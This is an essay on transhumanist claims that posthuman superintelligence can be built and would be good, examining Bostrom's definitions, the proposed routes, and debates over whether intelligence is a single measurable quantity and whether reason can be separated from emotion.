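# Posthuman superintelligence: the assumptions that it can be built and would be good

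## What transhumanists claim and what the claim assumes

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to exceed their present biological limits, so as to live far longer in good health, think better and feel better. Its supporters expect that people who went far enough would no longer be human in the ordinary sense, and they call such beings posthuman. Many also expect superintelligence, an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. It might be an altered person, a copy of a brain running on a computer, or a machine designed from scratch. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) defines transhumanism as a movement committed to both the "possibility and desirability" of using reason, and technology above all, to make human life fundamentally better. A reader could accept either claim, that this is possible or that it would be good, and reject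 the other.

### A short history

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, wrote an essay called "Transhumanism" in 1957. He usually gets the credit for the word, though according to Critical Posthumanism, a website on posthumanist thought, it is uncertain whether he coined it or when he first used it. He hoped for an existence "as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man", an early human whose fossils come from near Beijing (quoted on the web page *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*). The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) points out in *Transhumanism* that Huxley speculated about technology elsewhere but left it out of the essay, calling instead for "techniques of spiritual development".

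The technological programme took shape in California. Max More, a philosopher who had emigrated from Britain, started *Extropy Magazine* with Tom Morrow in 1988. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes the Principles of Extropy, whose first version appeared in 1990, as the first fully developed transhumanist philosophy. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) credits More with the first definition of "transhumanism" in its modern sense. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from trends, documenting exponential growth in several technologies like the growth Moore's law describes for computing power, which doubles every eighteen months to two years. Bostrom and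 the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement academically respectable.

Farman and Bostrom disagree about what is central to transhumanism. Farman thinks it is a thesis about the mind. On his account, transhumanists hold that the mind reduces to information, that machines can therefore become conscious, and that they will eventually make humans of flesh obsolete. Bostrom writes that transhumanism "does not depend on the feasibility of such radical technologies" as superintelligence or the copying of minds into computers. He thinks genetic screening of embryos, memory drugs and anti-ageing medicine could together transform human life, and that the movement would still have its agenda if nothing more dramatic arrived. Farman reports that the two tendencies are commonly called silicon-based and carbon-based transhumanism. I think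 most of the disagreement arises because Farman is describing the first and Bostrom the second.

The claim that humans could and should engineer minds far beyond their own is stronger than transhumanism itself and needs more premises. Showing that superintelligence is impossible would not refute the carbon-based programme of biological enhancement.

### What counts as posthuman, and as superintelligent

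In Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, a posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity. That means a "general central capacity" far above the maximum that any current human could reach without new technology. Bostrom lists three:

- healthspan, the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties such as the appreciation of music, humour or mathematics
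- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to situations and other people

Bostrom counts a being as posthuman if it has just one of the three capacities at a posthuman level. He gives no number for how far above the current human maximum that level is, and he admits that a posthuman level of emotion is hard to characterise, because people disagree about which emotional changes would be improvements. Healthspan is the clearest case. Some people stay healthy and productive until about 70. Jeanne Calment lived to 122, but she had declined a great deal since her twenties, so by Bostrom's measure even she did not have a healthspan of 122 years.

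The older term for superintelligence, "ultraintelligent machine", comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Such a machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better ones. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, widened the idea from machines to any intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but they do badly at much that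 a single brain finds easy, such as holding a conversation in real time.

In the FAQ, Bostrom also distinguishes weak superintelligence, a human intellect running faster (for instance, a thousand times faster on a computer), from strong superintelligence, which is also qualitatively smarter. He remarks that speeding up a dog's brain would never produce a human intellect. He concedes that the distinction may blur, since a human who had unlimited time and scrap paper and made no errors could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can.

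Posthuman and superintelligent are therefore different properties. Someone who is as vigorous at 170 as at 30 but has ordinary memory and reasoning would be posthuman by healthspan alone, and far from superintelligent. (Bostrom's imagined 170-year-old has also invented new art forms and speaks a language too rich for unaugmented humans, but the definition does not require this.) An AI system could be superintelligent without ever having been human, though it would still be posthuman in Bostrom's broad sense, since the FAQ includes completely synthetic intelligences among the possible posthumans. A therapy that doubled healthy life would prove that posthumans are possible, but it would not be evidence about superintelligence.

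### The routes

Transhumanists propose several ways of getting there.

- Biologists could enhance living humans with genetic engineering, drugs and anti-ageing therapies. Bostrom expects no single treatment to suffice; many smaller changes would have to add up.
- Surgeons could connect brains to computers through implants. Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, imagines new senses by this means, such as a kind of telepathy through radio transmitters with an interface to the brain.
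- Engineers could emulate a particular brain, which transhumanists call uploading. They would scan it, perhaps slice by slice under an electron microscope, reconstruct its network of neurons, add a working model of each type of neuron, and run the whole on a powerful computer.
- Engineers could build a thinking machine from scratch. Good expected vast artificial neural circuitry that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Bostrom adds evolutionary search and classical AI programming, which might produce something with no close resemblance to a brain.

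In the early 1960s, Good estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would spend that much before an ultraintelligent machine existed.

A successful machine would have advantages that no biological human could match. In a contribution to the online magazine Edge, Bostrom notes that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a living one, and that each copy of an artificial intellect could start with everything its predecessors had learned.

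The routes also differ in who the resulting being is. An enhanced human is, on most views, the same person as before. Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagree about whether an upload would be the original person, or conscious at all. A machine built from scratch would be a new being, so no one would have become posthuman.

### Possible, feasible, desirable

In this debate it is easy to confuse whether something is possible in principle, whether it is feasible in practice, and whether it is desirable. Something is possible in principle if no law of nature or truth about minds rules it out. It is feasible in practice if people could do it with the time, money and knowledge they can expect to have, at a risk they could accept. Molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom, illustrates the difference between possibility and feasibility. Many transhumanists had hoped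 to use it for brain scanning and cell repair. In 2003 Bostrom considered it fairly well established that the technology was possible in principle, but he found it much harder to tell how long it would take. He reported a common guess of about 2018, give or take a decade, for the first general-purpose assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley denied that such assemblers were even possible, at least if they were not biological.

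The best-known argument for minds above ours is about whether they are possible. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human philosophy or the complexities of human society, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that human brains are free of similar limits. People cannot visualise a 200-dimensional sphere, or read and remember every book in the Library of Congress. This is a fair reason to believe that minds could exceed the human level, but it doesn't show how to reach that level or how much work it would take.

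Good opened by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later, he took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and valued the machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

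Bostrom sorts the objections to posthumanity into five levels.

| Level | The objection in brief | What the objector holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "It can't be done" | Creating posthumans is, and will remain, impossible or infeasible |
| 1 | "It is too difficult/costly" | The attempt would be too risky, expensive or distracting; side effects and diverted resources belong here |
| 2 | "It would be too bad for society" | Success would bring inequality, discrimination, or conflict between humans and posthumans |
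| 3 | "Posthuman lives would be worse than human lives" | The lives themselves would have less value for those who live them |
| 4 | "We couldn't benefit" | Posthuman lives might be as good as ours or better, but it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans |

The first three levels rest on empirical claims and the last two on claims about value. Level 0 combines impossibility and infeasibility, which is awkward because an argument against one may not apply to the other.

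Bostrom's 2008 paper is the best-known defence of posthumanity, but it answers only the questions at levels 3 and 4. He explicitly sets aside feasibility, cost, risk and social consequences. He defends two modest claims: that some possible posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it *could* be good for most people now alive to enter at least one of them. Both claims could be true even if nobody ever manages to make a posthuman. They support a programme of action only when combined with answers to levels 0 to 2.

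### The assumptions

Transhumanists claim that humans could build posthuman superintelligence, that it would be good, and that humans should therefore work towards it. This claim includes nine assumptions.

1. Intelligence is a quantity that minds have more or less of, and the best human minds are far below its upper limit.
2. Reasoning can improve, or exist, apart from the emotions and the living body that go with it in humans.
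3. Drugs, genetic changes and implants can raise human intelligence far beyond the highest level any human has reached.
4. A mind depends on how its parts are organised and not on the material they consist of, a thesis called substrate independence, so that a detailed enough computer model of a brain would have that brain's mind.
5. Engineers can build a machine that matches human intelligence in general without copying a brain.
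6. Minds at about the human level would go on to design better ones, and the series would reach superintelligence before it petered out.
7. A posthuman life would be good for the one who lives it, and good for a human to grow into.
8. Greater intelligence would bring better values, or would at least solve human problems, so that others gain too.
9. People have good reason to act on the prospect now, before anyone has shown that they can achieve it.

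These do not form a simple chain in which every link must hold. Biological enhancement, brain emulation and machines built from scratch are alternatives, and if one of them works it does not matter that the other two fail. The assumptions about intelligence as a quantity and about reason as separable lie beneath all three. Suppose that the shared assumptions hold with probability *s*, and that, if they do, the three routes succeed with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, independently of one another. Then the probability that at least one route succeeds is

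*s* × [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)].

If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success given the shared assumptions, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. If the shared assumptions themselves have a 50% chance of being true, the total falls to about 33%. Adding routes raises the total, but never above *s*, the probability that the shared assumptions are true. Refuting one route therefore does limited damage to the case, whereas undermining a shared assumption weakens every route.

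That sum treats the routes to superintelligence as independent, which favors the transhumanist's case. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have suggested that the brain relies on quantum states inside its cells. Bostrom finds this implausible and assumes it is false. If they were right, and ordinary computers could not reproduce the effect, emulation and machine intelligence might well both fail for the same reason, while genetic enhancement would be unaffected.

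Whether the claim assumes that minds would design better minds depends on the route to superintelligence. An emulated brain running a thousand times faster than a living one would be a weak superintelligence without further design work. A drug or genetic changes that made people somewhat cleverer would lead to superintelligence only if those people went on to design better minds.

The routes to superintelligence also differ in the assumptions about value they need. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves consciousness open, so engineers could build a superintelligent machine even if no computer can have experiences. They would need only the weaker thesis that a machine can reproduce what human minds do. But Bostrom measures the value of a life by how well it goes for its subject, and it is doubtful that a system without experiences has a life that can go well or badly for it. If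 it does not, the case for building the machine rests entirely on its effects on everyone else, and Good could not determine whether those would be positive or negative. Bostrom also holds that as many living humans as possible should have the chance to become posthuman, and that a new posthuman population that merely supplemented or replaced them would fall short of the ideal. A superintelligent machine would meet that ideal only if it gave humans the means to change themselves.

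## Intelligence as a single quantity that can be raised

Every route to superintelligence assumes that intelligence comes in amounts. It is usually drawn as a line, with a small animal near the left end, a human genius some way along, and more line beyond them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) complains that most technical people draw it this way, as Bostrom does in *Superintelligence* (2014), as if intelligence were loudness in decibels. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They point out that predictions of explosive growth depend on it, because intelligence must be a quantity to be plotted as a rising curve.

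The claim that intelligence is a single quantity has stronger and weaker versions. The weakest is that minds can be ranked by intelligence, as runners are by finishing order. Saying how much more intelligent one mind is than another also requires units. Saying that one mind is twice as intelligent as another requires a true zero too, which length has and the Celsius scale lacks. An argument can establish a ranking without establishing units or a zero.

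### The chimpanzee argument

Bostrom uses a comparison with chimpanzees to place humans partway along a scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees cannot understand human philosophy or society and presumably have no inkling of what they are missing. Bostrom thinks humans may be in the same position relative to posthumans, in which case the thoughts and experiences open to us would be a tiny part of those that physics allows. He suggests that philosophers may have failed to settle the oldest questions because no human is clever enough to do so.

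The limit he means is one of brainpower, like people's inability to picture a 200-dimensional sphere. He does not claim that posthumans would have thoughts no computer could compute, or concepts that no finite sentence of a human language could express.

This example also shows where the comparison is weak. Mathematicians cannot picture that sphere, but they can write down its equation and calculate its volume. Writing, mathematics and computers let humans work with things they cannot hold in their heads, and chimpanzees have nothing comparable. So humans may be missing less than the comparison suggests. Notation doesn't remove the limit, though, because no human could finish an argument that takes ten thousand years to read, even if every step in it is easy.

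The argument also supports a looser view, in which species are not ranked along a single line. Bostrom's diagram shows a space of possible modes of being, with regions accessible to animals, humans, transhumans and posthumans. He notes that some animals have sonar or a magnetic sense, which humans lack. The chimpanzee is a convenient comparison because humans outdo chimpanzees at nearly everything that involves thinking. If we replace the chimpanzee with a bat, the argument still suggests that every species has blind spots, but no longer that one species is further along the line than the other.

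### What mental tests measure

The best evidence for a single quantity comes from tests on people. People who do well on tests of reasoning also tend to do well on tests of language, spatial thinking and pattern recognition. The psychologist Charles Spearman called what these abilities share the general intelligence factor, or g. In the simplest version of his theory, a person's score on any test is the sum of two parts,

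score on test *j* = *a*ⱼ × g + *s*ⱼ,

where *a*ⱼ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on g, and *s*ⱼ is whatever is specific to that test. With scores in standard units, the theory predicts that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. If a reasoning test had a loading of 0.8 and a vocabulary test 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.56.

Not all psychologists have accepted that there is a single general ability. Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities, and Howard Gardner argued for separate intelligences, including musical and interpersonal ones. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) describe a popular compromise, a hierarchy with general intelligence (g) at the top and more specialised abilities branching below it. They also report that IQ tests are among the most reliable tests in psychology and predict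 academic performance well, so it is meaningful to call one person smarter than another.

But g describes differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, scores wouldn't vary and psychologists would find no g, although everyone could reason as well as before. The correlations show which abilities vary together in a population, but not why. One property of the brain might be responsible, or good health and schooling might improve many abilities at once. So g doesn't show that there is one thing inside the head that an engineer could double.

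People who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at reasoning, but we can infer little about other kinds of minds from this correlation. A calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but cannot reason at all. Legg and Hutter imagine a computer with separate programs for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this shows human-level general intelligence. They argue that, at best, the tests indicate a broader ability only in humans.

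### Why an IQ of 200 means so little

IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since abandoned mental age, which never made sense for adults. They now fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. A modern IQ therefore shows how a person ranks within a comparison group. A score of 130, two standard deviations above the mean, is higher than about 98% of the group's scores.

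On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 200 is about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion scores that high. With roughly eight billion people alive, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them reached 200, even if the curve held that far out. No test-maker could check whether a question belonged at that level, because there is nobody to try it on. The meaning of the score also depends on which standard deviation the scale uses. Legg and Hutter report that a standard deviation of 25 is common in Europe, and on that scale 200 is only four standard deviations above the mean, a score reached by about one person in 32,000.

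An "IQ of 1,000" would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, which doesn't correspond to any rank in any population or to any particular ability. IQ also can't record a general improvement. If a drug made everybody better at reasoning, the average would be 100 again as soon as psychologists updated the norms. Anyone who hopes to raise human intelligence needs a measure that doesn't depend on how other people perform.

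### A measure for any agent

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found a common idea, which they put as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is whatever responds to the agent with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and receives a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

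They then add up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no short program. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each additional bit, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. An agent's intelligence is therefore its expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily.

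Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores low on this measure. It earns a very high reward in the chess environment, but chess has only a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it has tried, picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

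Legg and Hutter measure intelligence on a single scale that doesn't depend on a comparison group. An agent's total reward in each environment is at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, has the highest score. Kelly objects that believers in superhuman AI assume intelligence can grow without limit, when no other physical quantity is infinite. But superintelligence doesn't require unlimited growth, because a finite scale like this one can have plenty of room above humans.

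Legg and Hutter do not know whether the scale has room above humans. They suspect that people would do well in simple environments, but allow that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses. Nobody can calculate the answer, since no program can compute K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build.

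The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring performance in many environments but rejects the weights' basis in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. K also depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter treat this as nearly harmless because changing the language alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But K is in the exponent of each weight, so a shift of ten bits can multiply a weight by about a thousand, which could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more generally that any formula for overall intelligence might give some system a score of "3.56", while a similarly plausible formula would give it a very different score.

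### Speed, numbers and quality

Some kinds of superintelligence depend more than others on the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

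A clock is enough to measure a speed advantage, without any theory of intelligence. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Collective superintelligence comes from combining many minds, and its advantage depends on the problem. Ten thousand engineers can test ten thousand possible faults in a machine at once, but they cannot read one long proof ten thousand times faster, because each step depends on the one before. This category is broader than Bostrom's 1998 definition, which excluded companies and the scientific community, though it still requires superiority across the board.

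The chimpanzee argument concerns the quality of intelligence. Speeding up a dog's brain would not produce a human intellect, and adding more chimpanzees would presumably never produce a work of philosophy. If humans stand in the same relation to some possible mind, neither more time nor more people would close the gap. Superior quality is also the hardest form of superintelligence to define without a scale. Its clearest sign would be solving problems that people could not solve however long they worked on them.

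### Animals that refuse to line up

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, a parrot, a squirrel and an octopus. No scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks the idea of a ladder of intelligence is left over from the ladder of evolution, in which fish led to reptiles and reptiles to mammals, with humans on the top rung. Biologists abandoned that view of evolution long ago. Every living species comes from an equally long line of ancestors that managed to reproduce, so cockroaches are as highly evolved as people.

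*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch, reaches a similar view by considering what mental abilities are for. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, but these serve them well enough for the lives they lead. More ability isn't always better for an animal, because thinking uses energy and more information takes longer to sift.

These examples refute a single ranking of all minds, but they don't show that no mind is smarter than any other. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the ordinary use of "smarter" by arguing that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at free weights, weight machines and other tests of strength, and this doesn't require a pure essence of strength. "Smarter"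 can work the same way. Alexander's comparison is easy because Tyson would win every event, whereas the answer for a sprinter and a weightlifter would depend on the event.

A related objection is that intelligence is a collection of rules of thumb, each good for one task, with no simple formula behind them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that a machine that had mastered all the human rules of thumb would still be dangerous. Their reply concerns risk, but it also applies to ability, because what a mind can do doesn't depend on whether a simple theory explains it.

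### No free lunch

Some critics think mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which state, roughly, that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three objects, and a learner has seen the answers for two of them. Of the eight possible rules, two fit what the learner has seen, one giving the third object a 0 and the other a 1. If all eight rules are equally likely, any guess about the third object will be right half the time, so neither cleverness nor experience helps.

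François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay reproduced in *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017) that general intelligence does not exist. If intelligence is a method of solving problems, he reasoned, we can understand it only in relation to particular problems. He thought observation supports this, since AI programs do specific tasks such as playing Go or sorting images into categories, and the intelligence of an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus.

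The theorem assumes that all rules are equally likely, which isn't true in our world. If the first two objects are both 1, and rules with a simple pattern turn up more often than rules without one, a learner that bets on the pattern will beat one that guesses at random. Legg and Hutter likewise reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because the measure gives simple environments more weight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that human brains didn't evolve for the Moon, but astronauts could think there because past experience was still a guide to the future. Our thinking would fail in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past, but we don't live in one. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson,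 who calls the theorem trivial because it shows only that nobody can outdo brute-force search on random problems.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out minds better than ours. If it did, it would also rule out humans being better than chimpanzees at a wide range of tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim about trade-offs in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that a system with finite energy does better by learning a limited set of tasks than by spreading its energy over unlimited tasks, because the energy for each would shrink towards zero. That seems right, but it leaves open how large the limited set could be.

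### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused him of confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he holds that a brain is approximately a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, so it could in principle learn anything computable, given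 enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess.

Two months later LeCun replied in a paper written with Goldfeder and two others. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they think is far from obvious, real people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

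Much of this disagreement is about a word. Hassabis means what a system could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun means what it can do with the resources it has. LeCun's sense matters more to whether minds could exceed ours, and there his argument helps the transhumanists. Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum of intelligence. Chess provides some for at least one field, since a program that beats Carlsen is not even hard to write, according to Goldfeder and colleagues. If evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive and poor at most other things, human performance should be far below the limit in many fields.

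LeCun and his co-authors still propose that AI researchers aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can fill in skills humans lack. A single system that did all this would come close to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. But they reject the name "general" and the idea that one system should try to do everything.

### Superiority without a scale

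Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparing an intellect with the best human brains field by field, without mentioning a total. This suggests replying to Kelly and to Chilson and Schwitzgebel that superintelligence needs no single scale, only superiority in each field that humans care about. The table applies this comparison to a chess engine and an octopus, using invented scores. The best human in each field gets 100, so no actual person would have every score in the "best human" column.

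| Field | Best human | Chess engine | Octopus | Imagined superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 150 | 0 | 130 |
| Conversation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Scientific research | 100 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Opening an unfamiliar container | 100 | 0 | 40 | 130 |
| Hiding on a reef | 100 | 0 | 400 | 130 |

As the critics say, the order of the total scores depends entirely on how the fields are weighted. If all five fields count equally, the octopus averages 88 and the chess engine 30. If chess counts for half and the other four fields share the rest, the chess engine gets 75 and the octopus 55. If hiding on a reef counts for half, the octopus gets 205, the highest score in the table, above even the superintelligence.

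The field-by-field test needs no weights. The chess engine fails it in four fields out of five, and so does the octopus. The imagined superintelligence passes, and it would have a higher total than the best humans under any weights, because a weighted average of scores above 100 is always above 100. It loses to the chess engine at chess and to the octopus on the reef, but the definition compares it only with humans. So the many dimensions of animal minds are no obstacle to the idea of superintelligence. The chapter from Stellenbosch accepts that a mind superior on every dimension is logically possible.

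The trade-off argument is much weaker here too. Kelly says that a mind that does everything cannot match specialists at their own jobs, but a superintelligence only has to beat humans, who face trade-offs of their own and run on about 20 watts. His historical argument is better. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outdo any human at running, lifting and cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything physical, and he expects the same of minds. He may well be right about what people will want to build, since separate tools are usually cheaper. But a program that passed each problem to the right specialist could do as well as the best one available in every field, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for a network of computers. This would be harder for abilities like general wisdom, for which there is no specialist to call on.

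This reply works without difficulty only when one mind is best in every field. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "practically every" field, and once a mind falls short in one, someone must decide how much that matters, which means weighting the fields again. Suppose a system scored 1,000 in four fields and 60 in a fifth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be uneven in this way, superhuman in some fields and below human level in others, as current ones already are. Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether such a system would count as superintelligent.

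A drug or redesign that improved every ability would raise intelligence by anyone's measure, but one that improved memory at the expense of attention would raise it only for people who valued memory more than attention. A forecast that intelligence will double and then double again needs a scale with units and a zero, which being the best in every field does not provide.

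## Reason as a faculty separate from emotion and body

The field-by-field comparison treats each ability separately. Improving a living person's reasoning would require the abilities to be fairly separate in the brain as well. If a change that sharpens reasoning also blunts fear, sympathy or motivation, the person may become better at puzzles but worse at much else. Susan Levin, a philosopher at Smith College, thinks that transhumanists have overlooked this problem.

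### Levin's charge

In *Posthuman Bliss?* (2021), Levin accuses transhumanists of "rational essentialism", the view that reason is the core of what we are. She argues that they rank reason above everything else in the mind, equate it with processing information, and picture the mind as a set of compartments that technology could adjust one at a time.

Levin's evidence for the ranking comes partly from what defenders of enhancement write about unpleasant emotions. The bioethicists Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane argued in 2009 that parents should choose children with the best chance of the best life, and that this gives them strong reasons to prevent "even an innate tendency to negative affect" (affect means emotion and mood). Levin (2017), in *Enhancing Future Children*, takes them to want the capacity for strong anger or fear genetically deleted. She objects that these emotions are useful.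 You may be angry with a close friend who keeps falling short of her own standards because you know how much better she could do, and anger at injustice moves people to fight it. She also cites the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, who thinks people need fear as well as empathy to feel guilt in advance and so make moral rules their own.

This reading goes beyond what Savulescu and Kahane wrote, because a tendency is different from a capacity. Someone who seldom feels low can still grieve at a funeral, and parents who hoped for a cheerful child would not usually want one who couldn't grieve.

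Levin's objection to how transhumanists define reason is stronger. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, she complains that they conflate reason with cognition and define cognition as acquiring, processing and using information. She thinks this leaves out the creativity and insight that scientific discovery requires. If she is right, enhancing cognition in this sense would not produce superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which includes scientific creativity. She also finds the definitions inconsistent. In one paper, Savulescu and his co-authors describe cognition as logical competence, comprehension and critical analysis, while in another Savulescu counts patience, empathy and a sunny temperament as kinds of intelligence. If empathy is part of cognition, transhumanists must explain how better reasoning would strengthen it, and if it is an emotion, why it should stay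 when other emotions should go.

The idea that reason and emotion occupy separate compartments of the brain matters most for feasibility. If reason and anger each have their own machinery, an engineer could strengthen one and weaken the other. In an interview for *The Debate Over Transhumanism* (Ebbets, 2021), Levin traces transhumanists' confidence that they can target particular faculties to this picture of the brain and to mistaken ideas about genes. She thinks the picture is false, and concludes that nobody can raise reason on its own and that nobody should want to. Evidence that reason and emotion share machinery bears on the first conclusion, while the second depends on how much emotion contributes to good judgement.

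### Rival theories of emotion

Basic-emotion theorists hold that evolution gave humans a small set of distinct emotions, such as fear, anger and disgust, each with its own pattern in the brain, body and face. Dual-process theorists divide the mind into quick, automatic reactions, many of them emotional, and slow, deliberate reasoning. The psychologist Joshua Greene uses this division to explain why people recoil from pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, even when they can see that his death would save five others. Levin argues that both theories treat reason and emotion as separate, and that appraisal theory has superseded them.

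Appraisal theorists think that an emotion starts with an evaluation of what is happening. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* lists some of the criteria: how new the event is, how pleasant it is, whether it helps or hinders the person's goals, and how well the person can cope. Together, these evaluations determine which emotion follows and how strong it is. Suppose an employee hears that her job will end in a month. The news is unexpected, unpleasant and an obstacle to her goals. If she sees no way of coping, she will probably be frightened. If she thinks she can fight the decision, she is more likely to be angry. If a rival firm then offers her a better job, the same news may come as a relief.

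Levin relies most on the version of appraisal theory developed by the Swiss psychologist Klaus Scherer. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* quotes Scherer and Agnes Moors's description of an emotional episode as having five components: appraisal of the situation, preparation for action, bodily responses such as a faster heartbeat, expression, and subjective feeling. Appraisals come before conscious feeling, according to the summary of Scherer's theory in *A framework for infants’ emerging affect-cognition interface*. They are cognition in a wide sense, because they evaluate information, but they are not deliberate reasoning. So appraisal theory does remove the separation between emotion and cognition in the wide sense, but it doesn't follow that cognition in the narrow sense, such as working through a proof, depends on emotion.

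Psychologists have not settled the dispute as firmly as Levin suggests. Critics of basic-emotion theory often point out how much emotions vary with context. Colombetti (2009) examines some of these criticisms in *From Affect Programs to Dynamical Discrete Emotions* and argues that emotions could still be discrete. *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds* notes that others have revived William James's view that an emotion is only the perception of one's own bodily changes.

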